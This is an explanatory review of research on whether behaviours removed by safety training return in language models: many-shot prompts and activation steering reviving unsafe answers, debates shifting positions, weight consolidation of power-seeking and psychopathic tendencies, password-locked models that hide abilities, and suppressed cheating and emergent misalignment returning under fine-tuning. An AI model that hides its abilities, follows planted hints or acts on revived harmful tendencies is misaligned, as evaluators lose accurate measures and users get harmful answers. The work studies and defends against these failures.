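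Arora and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Base, which has only been pretrained, and Instruct, which Meta also post-trained. Instruct had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour on the questionnaires and the safety requests. With enough examples, the posterior still levelled off near its maximum in both versions. They conclude that post-training changed the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of them. They suggest that developers may spend too little computation on post-training, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior.

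The fitted values in their appendix don't match this conclusion neatly. On the safety requests, p was 0.85 for Base and 0.39 for Instruct, so under the law Instruct would be less than half as likely as Base to start complying, even with a fully saturated posterior. On the questionnaires, p instead rose from 0.53–0.63 in Base to 0.98–1.00 in Instruct, while K fell to 24–42% of its Base value. Post-training seems to have changed more than the prior, but a change in one fitted value can partly offset a change in another, so none of these numbers is reliable on its own.

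The law also fit worst on the safety requests, where its error ranged from 19% of the average probability for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 121% for one Gemma model. The competing formulas did about as badly. Across all the tests, the four formulas had average errors of 16–17%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore describe their results as compatible with a Bayesian account and do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

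These limits don't undermine the observation that Llama's post-training did not stop long prompts from bringing back unsafe behaviour. The explanation that only the prior had changed is much less certain.

### Examples combined with steering

If suppression lowers a prior, something other than examples might raise it again. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the intermediate values that the network computes. To find the vector, they recorded the average values for two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracted one average from the other. In their account, examples add evidence for a behaviour, and steering changes its prior. Both contribute to the logarithm of the odds, so their effects simply add up:

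log odds = am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

Here m is the steering strength, a is its effect per unit, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and N is the number of examples. The constants γ and α describe how evidence builds up. If α is between 0 and 1, each example adds less evidence than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues included this discount because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from long prompts.

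The discount makes a lower prior a more effective safeguard. With the priors and likelihood ratio from the earlier illustration and α = 0.5, the suppressed task becomes the more probable one after 71 examples if its prior is 1 in 10,000, and after 282 if its prior is 1 in 100 million. Without the discount, it takes 9 and 17 examples. Steering that multiplies the suppressed task's odds by 100 reduces the 71 examples to 18, and equally strong steering in the opposite direction raises them to 159.

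Bigelow and colleagues tested their equation on post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with up to 128 examples per prompt. Each example was a questionnaire answer that fit one of three undesirable personality traits or one of two nihilistic outlooks. After fitting the equation to results at some steering strengths, they used it to predict Llama's answers at others. The predictions correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The equation also predicted how many examples were needed to make the answer showing the trait the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

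The much larger Llama 3.1 70B began to match a trait after a few examples, in many cases sooner than the smaller models. Suppression was also slower in larger networks on artificial text. Together, these results suggest that larger models recover traits from a prompt more easily, though one large model is weak evidence for a trend.

A sudden rise in a behaviour after a number of examples does not prove that the model already had it. In a further experiment, Bigelow and colleagues showed a model financial sentences with swapped labels, so that it had to learn new meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". Nobody had suppressed this mapping, and the model had probably never used it. The equation still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed considerably more examples than it did for the personality traits.

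The account is also limited to choices between one behaviour and its opposite, relies on a single way of building steering vectors, and describes average behaviour better than individual answers. Very strong steering pushed the yes-or-no answers towards chance, even after long prompts. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues could not tell whether that model represents the traits differently or their method had failed to find them.

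### Debate and long reading

The experiments so far used prompts made of repeated examples. In ordinary use, a context fills with conversation and documents, which can also change how a model answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on newer models. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task that added text to its context, and asked the same question again. They also measured behaviour by having the model choose an action or a software tool that implied one position or the other.

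In the debate task, two models from different developers argued opposing sides for ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries that one model had answered and another had refused. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures before answering 51 political survey questions. The table gives Geng and colleagues' figures for how often the models' positions and choices of action changed.

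| Model | Debate: stated position | Debate: action | Reading: stated position | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

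One-sided persuasion changed GPT-5's stated position even more often, in 60.8% to 72.7% of cases, depending on whether the other model used information, values, social norms, empathy or the views of prominent people. When the models searched for material themselves instead of reading an assigned text, their stated positions changed less often, from 1.7% of cases for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. The 1.7% rate also shows that GPT-5's answers to the political questions were fairly stable, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the 13.5% rate after it read an assigned text.

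After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice of action much more often than its stated position, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 did the reverse. In longer persuasive conversations, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, but actions kept changing in later rounds. A developer who only asked a model about its views after a few rounds could therefore miss later changes in its actions.

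These results show that newer models remain sensitive to their context, but they don't measure recovery, because a model that started refusing after a debate counts as changed just as much as one that stopped refusing. Geng and colleagues also chose safety queries on which models already disagreed, so the rates are weak evidence about requests that every model refuses. The comparison with Llama 3.1 is also loose, because nobody ran the same test on both generations.

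### Writing a prompt's effect into the weights

A behaviour that returns because of a prompt normally disappears when the prompt is removed, so a new conversation starts from the model's original prior. This limits the harm from any single prompt, but software can train a model to behave as if the prompt were still there. Test-time training is one way to store what the model learns from a prompt in its weights. In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) developed another, which they call memory consolidation.

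In Cortex, the model reads a context, writes questions for which that context might be useful, and answers them with the context in view. A copy of the model then trains on the same questions without the context, learning to reproduce the original's output probabilities and intermediate values. This training changes only newly added weights in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The developer can merge these weights into the model afterwards.

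Zhang and colleagues measure success by the consolidation rate, the share of the context's effect that remains once the context is gone:

consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) ÷ (score with the context − original score)

If a model scores 20 on its own, 80 with the context and 77 without the context after training, the rate is 57 ÷ 60, or 95%. A second measure, the retention rate, is the updated model's score on things that should not change divided by the original model's score on them.

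Two of the contexts were instructions to adopt an undesirable tendency. One described seeking power, and the other described a trait that Zhang and colleagues measured with a psychopathy questionnaire. With Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, both versions of Cortex kept about 95–100% of the change after the instruction was removed. A short text was enough to give these models a lasting tendency, without any examples written by people.

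The side effects are largely unknown. For power-seeking, the retention rate of 99–100% measures only the fluency of the answers, and Zhang and colleagues report no retention rate for the psychopathy questionnaire. They also did not test whether earlier training had suppressed these tendencies. Cortex shows that a tendency induced by a prompt can become permanent, but it is not known whether this works equally well for a trained-out behaviour recovered through examples.

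The same method can train a suppression into the weights. Zhang and colleagues did this with refusals, first instructing models to refuse questions about ten well-known entities. On GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, Cortex kept 97–100% of the effect but only 76–83% of the performance that should not have changed. Most of the loss was in related knowledge. Across three models, scores on related questions that the models should still have answered fell by about 9 to 20 points out of 100, while accuracy on a general reasoning test fell by at most 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues caution that fewer correct answers about an entity do not show that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

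Changes written into the weights can fade too. In a longer experiment, Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 14B 50 new facts, one after another. The better version of Cortex ended with a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%, but this depended on rehearsing questions about earlier facts during each update. Accuracy on a fact stayed above 96% after 25 further updates with rehearsal, but without it fell to 40.5% in one version of Cortex and 8.0% in the other, even though the weights that had stored the earlier facts were frozen. Later updates had changed the inputs to those weights and how the rest of the network used their output.

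## Hidden capabilities unlocked by a few demonstrations

Examples in a prompt don't always bring out what a model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. These are model organisms, models that researchers deliberately give a known fault so they can study it. One model was trained to answer multiple-choice questions badly without the password, even when the prompt contained a correctly answered question. Fine-tuning on a few hundred correct answers restored most of its performance. Because the password shows that the model already had the ability, fine-tuning must have elicited it rather than taught it.

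### Locking a model

Locking needs a strong source of answers and a weak one. For each problem x, the training set contains two kinds of pair:

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Supervised fine-tuning on dataset D trained the model to imitate the strong source when the prompt contained the password and the weak source otherwise. In 80% of the weak pairs, the prompt included a wrong password, so the model had to learn the exact one. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the model by fine-tuning it without the password, on problems they had not used to lock it.

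For most tasks, the researchers generated the strong answers with the model they were about to lock, after training it further on the task. They generated the weak answers with a smaller model, which they first trained to imitate the strong model so that it would make a real attempt at each problem.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of weak answers | Demonstrations used to unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
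| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining a bug in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

The measure is correctness, the share of new problems the model gets right when it always chooses its most probable next token. Programs had to pass tests, and explanations of bugs had to be close in meaning to a reference explanation. A separate model that compares texts judged the closeness, but only roughly, since Greenblatt and colleagues set the cut-off after checking 50 explanations by hand.

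### How many demonstrations it took

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A worked solution gives the model hundreds of tokens to imitate, while the letter of a correct option carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise. Even a single demonstration involved many training steps, because the model went over the same text repeatedly. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the best test results, which makes the figures slightly optimistic.

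The model's explanations of bugs never became as good as those it gave with the password, however many of GPT-4's explanations it trained on. Training on demonstrations from the strong model itself closed most of the gap, so the model had the ability, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor way to bring it out.

Weaker demonstrations had a similar effect on the other tasks. When the answers came from Llama 7B, an older and less capable model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but usually did much worse than they did with the password. More demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score on such a test could be due to weak demonstrations rather than the limits of the model.

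### Unlocking spreads to other problems

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of mathematics, such as algebra, restored performance in the others almost completely. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other. On MMLU, training on one subject usually had a strong effect on performance in others, but the effect was less even.

Greenblatt and colleagues then gave each subject its own password, so that a model could in principle keep one ability locked while showing another. Unlocking one subject still unlocked others, about as strongly as with a single password. They suggest that "correct answers" is a more prominent category to the model than "correct answers in biology". A developer who suppresses several abilities separately therefore can't assume that recovering one will leave the others suppressed. The subject-specific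 passwords also locked abilities less cleanly, with a smaller gap between performance with and without the password than in single-password models.

### When answers can only be graded

For some tasks, nobody can write good demonstrations, but a program or a person can still tell good answers from bad ones. Greenblatt and colleagues tested simple forms of reinforcement learning for this situation. In expert iteration, for example, the locked model attempts many problems, a grader picks the best attempts, and the model trains on them before trying again.

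Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs, but only if the locked model was already right some of the time. In mathematics, a model locked to imitate Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution, so there was little to reward and recovery was much weaker. A model locked to produce random tokens did not recover at all on most tasks. Brief training on mediocre demonstrations often made the later reinforcement learning faster, presumably because the model then produced some correct answers to reward.

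### What a password lock can show

About half of the locking examples are strong answers, so the training maintains the hidden ability while teaching the model to hide it. Ordinary safety training doesn't reinforce the behaviour that developers want to remove, and may damage the model's ability to produce it. These experiments therefore show that a few demonstrations can unlock an intact ability, but not how intact abilities are after safety training.

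The hidden ability may also have been unusually easy to find, because most of the strong answers came from a model with extra training on exactly that task. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to build locks that resist fine-tuning, so a developer who did try might build stronger ones.

The researchers had added the lock after pretraining, and such late changes may be shallow, so they also tested small models (18 million weights) on an artificial task, applying a sequence of functions to four digits. In the weak version, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through later fine-tuning. More locking data also made a fine-tuned lock harder to undo. The number of demonstrations needed was still small. However, these models had also been trained to show the strong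 behaviour when given the password, so the experiment tests the depth of the lock, not the effect of leaving an ability unused.

Further training of the locked models on the weak answers alone, without any good demonstrations, slightly raised correctness on two of the four main tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it means that some recovery can come from disturbing the weights.

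In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ways of unlocking models with an ordinary password lock and models locked by circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal values on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both types, but activation steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-breaking lock. Steering reliably shifted personality traits in the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, but its success with tendencies may not carry over to hidden capabilities.

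### Reverse fine-tuning

Reverse fine-tuning is closer to ordinary suppression because it uses no password. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small model, fine-tuned it on something else until the original behaviour disappeared, and then fine-tuned it again on the original kind of data. They also trained control models that had never had the behaviour.

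Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. The model recovered its ability to count a within about 100 to 1,000 training steps if pretraining had also included plenty of practice with b, and in about 3,000 steps if it had included very little. The control, which had learned to count b and was then taught to count a, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only with larger changes to the weights at each step.

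If steps are used as a proxy for examples, the savings are roughly 78–98% in the first case but only 33% in the second. So how much survived depended on how the old and new tasks were related.

Jain and colleagues also pretrained models on short children's stories and then tried to stop them from writing plot twists. The first method, filtering, was to fine-tune the models on stories without twists, and the second added a randomisation step. The table shows how many of the models' stories contained a twist during reverse fine-tuning.

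| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, larger learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, smaller learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomisation, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and randomisation, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

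Filtering alone had barely suppressed the twists, so their quick return to 81% or 88% of stories is weak evidence. The randomised models make a better comparison because they started at the same 12% as the control. They recovered faster over the first 300 steps, but by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The percentages are also noisy. With a third method, the share of stories with twists rose from 31% to 88%, fell to 50% and then rose to 75%.

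Greenblatt and colleagues know that the ability is present, but their training keeps it in use. Jain and colleagues let it go unused, so they rely on the control to show that something survived. The twists more closely resemble a behaviour that a developer trains out, and there the advantage over the control was real but modest.

### Measuring how much training adds

Counting examples gives a one-letter answer the same weight as a two-page solution. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose counting information instead. They argue that accuracy and loss curves can't distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data.

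If a model gives the correct answer probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits. Donoway and colleagues add up the cost of each training answer at the moment the model first meets it, before it learns from that answer. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model. The difference is the excess description length (EDL):

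EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to problem xᵢ under the weights θᵢ₋₁, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new problems.

Suppose two models both start at 4 bits per answer and finish at 0.5. The first uses 4 bits on its first example and 0.5 on each of the next nine, a total of 8.5. The finished model would use 5 bits on the same ten answers, so EDL is 3.5 bits. The second model needs 1,000 examples at an average of 2 bits each, a total of 2,000. Once finished, it would use 500 bits on the same examples, so its EDL is 1,500 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had far more to learn.

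With only one training example, EDL can't exceed the number of bits needed to encode that one answer. If one example greatly improves a model on a wide range of problems, the model must already have had most of what it needs to solve them.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model already knew. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

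The never-taught control is still needed alongside EDL, because a simple new habit also takes few bits to learn. EDL also depends on the training procedure, and it can be negative if training makes the model worse on new cases. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may improve early on because it is learning the expected answer format rather than gaining an ability.

Another measure is how many of the model's weights have to change. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. For models of different sizes and families, the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap recovered fits a logistic curve, which rises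 slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This agrees with the low intrinsic dimensions that Aghajanyan and colleagues found.

### Reinforcement learning from one problem

The most extreme results come from training on a single problem. Nobody had suppressed mathematics in these models, so the experiments are evidence about elicitation in general and only indirectly about recovery. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on one algebra problem, rewarding it when its final answer matched the given one. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to about 74%. Training on 1,209 problems gave about the same result.

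The single training problem can't have taught the model much. Before training on it, the model already carried out the key steps of the solution with high probability, and 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is more accurate than the official 12.8. The model still got a lot of practice, since it attempted the problem 1,024 times at every training step. Its accuracy on the problem levelled off within 100 training steps, but its test score kept rising slowly for more than a thousand.

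Wang and colleagues then changed the answer they rewarded. The table gives the best MATH500 score in each run.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the official answer | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model could guess | 57.0% |
| Reward for a wrong answer it never guessed | 64.4% |
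| No reward, only pressure towards more varied output | 63.4% |

Even a model that had learned to give a wrong answer to its only training problem gained 21 points on the test, so the gain didn't come from what it learned about that problem. Some of it came from better answer formatting, which Wang and colleagues found was also a large part of the improvement from training on the full set of problems. They report that the sail problem helped beyond this, but bad formatting was partly responsible for the low starting score, which makes the hidden ability look larger than it was.

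Other models gained less. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and only to 19.8% with 1,209, so the number of examples was probably not the limit. The large gains seem to depend on the model already having much more mathematical ability than its first answers suggest.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to other subjects. Reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and an artificial problem that combined several subjects improved it more. A mathematics problem contains no biology, so the model must have already had that knowledge.

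*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reproduced the effect only in areas where a model was already strong. In mathematics, one such area for Qwen2.5-7B, training on one problem worked as well as training on a full dataset. On difficult logic tasks, where both tested models were weak, a single example brought minimal improvement.

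## Trained-out tendencies under further training

Developers often keep training a model after suppressing an unwanted tendency, and anyone can train a model whose weights are public. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether suppression survives further training. They gave models a known fault, suppressed it with several methods, and then trained the models on either examples of the fault or unrelated material.

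### Two planted faults

To train in one fault, a form of cheating, He and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Some hints were remarks from a supposed expert, and others looked like part of an answer key. In the training answers, the reasoning mentioned the hint partway through and ended on the wrong option.

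The test for the fault used 200 new questions, each asked with and without a hint. Of the questions that a model answers correctly without a hint, the exploit rate is the share on which the hint makes it switch to the planted option. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate rose from 26.1% before the fault was planted to 70.3% afterwards, so the training strengthened a tendency that the model already had.

The other fault relies on a finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on program code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the harmful behaviour extends far beyond the training examples. In one example from He and colleagues, a user says they are bored and the model suggests taking expired medication.

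He and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-OSS-20B, but it was too weak in Qwen3-4B to study. They collected 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each answer fitted human values on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers below 30 as misaligned. The misalignment rate was 29.5%, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

Suppressing the two faults requires different data. For the cheating, He and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning and correct answers. Broad misalignment has no cue like these hints to target, so they used 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

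### Training from partly misaligned answers

He and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these good answers with several other methods. One was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. Training then compares the reward for each answer with those for the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

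Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the cheating experiment, a correct answer received a reward of +1 and the planted answer −1. If three of four answers are correct and one follows the hint to the planted answer, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the planted one has −1.73. If all four are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Once a model mostly behaves well, the fault therefore rarely appears in the sampled answers, and GRPO provides little training against it.

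He and colleagues designed prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning (PEARL) to fill this gap. They sample 50 answers to each question from the faulty model and keep the bad ones. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each question from the beginning, as in GRPO, but also continues some of the bad answers from a random point. For these answers, only the continuation affects the reward and the weights. For example, if the bad answer is already following a hint at that point, the model gets a reward of +1 for returning to the question and finding the correct answer.

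The method follows an older idea in imitation learning, that a learner should practise in the situations its own mistakes lead to. It is also motivated by evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

PEARL changes both the starting points and the way the model learns from them. To separate these effects, He and colleagues compared it with Prefix-SFT, which uses the same bad starting points but trains the model to imitate a prepared recovery, whereas PEARL rewards recoveries that the model finds itself.

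### How much of the cheating returned

After suppression, He and colleagues trained the models further on either the data that had created the fault or 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, which had nothing to do with hints. The table gives the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs.

| Method | After suppression | After 500 examples of the fault | After 2,000 examples of the fault | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
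|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The cheating came back much more slowly than the hidden capabilities of password-locked models, which often returned after a single good demonstration. For SFT and GRPO, the change in cheating after 500 examples was smaller than the variation between runs. Even after 2,000 examples, no method's cheating rate came close to the faulty model's 70.3%. By then, the SFT and GRPO models cheated more than the original model had before anyone planted the fault, while the PEARL model still cheated less.

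These counts don't show whether the fault survived suppression, because He and colleagues report no control for the cheating experiment, such as the original model trained on the same 2,000 examples. Planting the fault took three passes through the same data, but with different training settings, so that number is only a rough guide to how fast a new model learns the fault.

PEARL's lower final rate is also partly due to its lower starting point. After 2,000 examples, its exploit rate had risen by 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for SFT and GRPO. But the odds of cheating had risen about 14-fold with PEARL, 9-fold with SFT and 8-fold with GRPO. With the unrelated reasoning data, the odds roughly doubled for all three. PEARL clearly suppressed the cheating more strongly, but whether the cheating also returned more slowly depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points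 or odds.

In Qwen3-4B, suppression by SFT withstood heavy retraining better than suppression by PEARL. Right after suppression, PEARL had the lower exploit rate, at 1.6% compared with 3.9% for SFT. After retraining on 500 examples of the fault, both rates were about 7.5%, and after 2,000 examples, SFT's was lower. He et al. attribute this to SFT's training data, which targets the hints directly. SFT used the same kind of data in GPT-OSS-20B but had no such advantage there, so the model must matter too.

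GRPO alone failed in Qwen3-4B, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8%. The faulty model probably gave the planted answer so consistently that there were few good answers to reward. A short round of SFT before GRPO brought the rate down to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints was then 40.8%, compared with 49.7% for PEARL. Training the failed GRPO model on the unrelated reasoning data also reduced its exploit rate, to 5.2%, so further training can weaken a bad tendency as well as revive one.

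The models might have learned only to correct their final answer while still reasoning towards the hinted one. He et al. checked this on 30 hinted questions by having GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning without the final line. When the faulty model gave the correct final answer, its reasoning pointed to the hinted answer 33% of the time. Every suppression method reduced this to 7% or less. Suppression therefore changed the reasoning as well as the final answer, although 30 questions is a small sample.

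### Broad misalignment compared with a control

The results for broad misalignment include a control that the cheating experiment lacks. This model, labelled "Base" in He and colleagues' appendix, trained on the same insecure code without any suppression. Its initial scores match those of the original GPT-OSS-20B, so it appears never to have had the fault before this training. The table gives the misalignment rates. In this comparison, GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of SFT.

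| Method | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (control) | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

There were only 6,000 different examples, so 18,000 means three passes through the data.

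All four suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than the control. The control reached 13.3% misalignment after 2,000 examples. The SFT model was still at 11.4% after 12,000 and passed 13.3% before 18,000, so it needed six to nine times as many examples, equivalent to savings of −500% to −800%.

The negative savings look like removal by the practical standard that compares relearning with first learning. But the suppressed models had also trained on safe answers, and the control had not. That training may slow the learning of this fault in any model, including one that never had it. A fairer control would be the original model, given the same safety training before it saw the insecure code. Without that comparison, the negative savings show that suppression gave the models some protection, but not whether any of the fault remained.

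Protection varied widely between methods. One alternative, training the faulty model to recognise its own writing, ended at 25.7% after 18,000 examples, almost the same as the control. Another, fine-tuning the faulty model on 6,000 examples of secure code, ended at 16.8%.

A low misalignment rate immediately after suppression did not always last. On 48 other questions held out from all training, Prefix-SFT began with the lowest rate, 1.2%, but rose to 12.5% after further training on 18,000 examples, while PEARL rose from 1.6% to 2.0%. Because both methods use the same bad beginnings, PEARL's advantage seems to come largely from letting the model find its own recoveries.

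PEARL also generates up to three times as many answers as GRPO during training, so part of its lead could come from the extra answers. He and colleagues ran both without the initial SFT and gave GRPO the same number of answers as PEARL. After 18,000 examples, GRPO had a misalignment rate of 1.5%, much closer to PEARL's 0.12% than GRPO's 6.3% in the table.

GPT-4o-mini supplied both the rewards during training and the final ratings, so PEARL might have trained the model to score well with this particular judge. Three other models rated the answers as a check. The largest, Qwen3-235B, produced the same ranking, rating 13.3% of the SFT model's answers as misaligned after 18,000 examples, compared with 6.5% for GRPO and 0.5% for PEARL.

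Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring broad misalignment back. The SFT model's rate even fell, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

Brief fine-tuning introduced both faults shortly before they were suppressed. A tendency that developed during pretraining might be harder to suppress, just as password locks learned from the start of training were harder to undo.

### Subtracting the original model's own change

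Further training can strengthen a tendency even in a model that nobody has tried to correct. He and colleagues do not report how training on the unrelated reasoning data affected the original model's exploit rate, so the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% after SFT may not be a relapse. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) includes a comparison with further training of the original model.

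They studied cue following, in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is B" changes a model's answer. Nobody had planted this fault. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B already switched to the wrong option that a cue suggested on 49.0% and 55.5% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the cue. Gupta and colleagues compared four versions, which match different things between the two cases:

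- the text of the answer
- the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes
- its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on others
- how often the model chooses the suggested option

They then fine-tuned every model, including the originals, on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples. To measure relapse, they calculated how much of each method's improvement was lost:

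share lost = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (original model's rate before − rate before)

"Before" and "after" refer to this last round of fine-tuning. The adjusted version first subtracts the original model's own rise from the numerator.

| Model and what the training matched | Cue following before | Cue following after | Improvement lost | Lost after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 58.9% | – | – |
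| Gemma, answer text | 11.6% | 18.5% | 19% | −8% |
| Gemma, activations | 24.1% | 33.0% | 36% | −4% |
| Gemma, attention | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45% | 3% |
| Gemma, answer rates | 9.1% | 19.9% | 27% | 2% |
| Llama, original | 55.5% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Llama, answer text | 35.0% | 49.2% | 67% | −7% |
| Llama, activations | 23.6% | 43.4% | 62% | 16% |
| Llama, attention | 27.4% | 42.7% | 54% | 3% |
| Llama, answer rates | 4.2% | 19.2% | 29% | 1% |

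Matching attention in Gemma, for example, reduced cue following by 23.3 points, from 49.0% to 25.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised it by 10.6 points, or 45% of the reduction, but the same fine-tuning also raised it by 9.9 points in the original Gemma. Subtracting this leaves 0.7 points, or 3% of the reduction.

Most of the apparent relapse therefore came from a general effect of the fine-tuning. The clearest exception was Llama after activation matching, which lost 16% even after the adjustment. This loss appeared in all three runs, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

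The adjustment also assumes that a ten-point rise means the same at any starting rate. Llama's rate of following a cue rose by about 15 points after its training on answer rates, much like the original model's. But Llama's odds of following a cue increased almost sixfold, while the original model's less than doubled. This was the largest relapse in the experiment when measured in odds. Gupta and colleagues planned neither analysis in advance and treat both as exploratory.

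The adjusted relapse was larger for kinds of cue that the training had not included. In Gemma, after subtracting the original model's own rise, the version that matched activations lost 42% of its improvement on these cues, and the version that matched attention lost 50%. However, both versions had improved only slightly on these cues, so a small change in the rate produces a large percentage.

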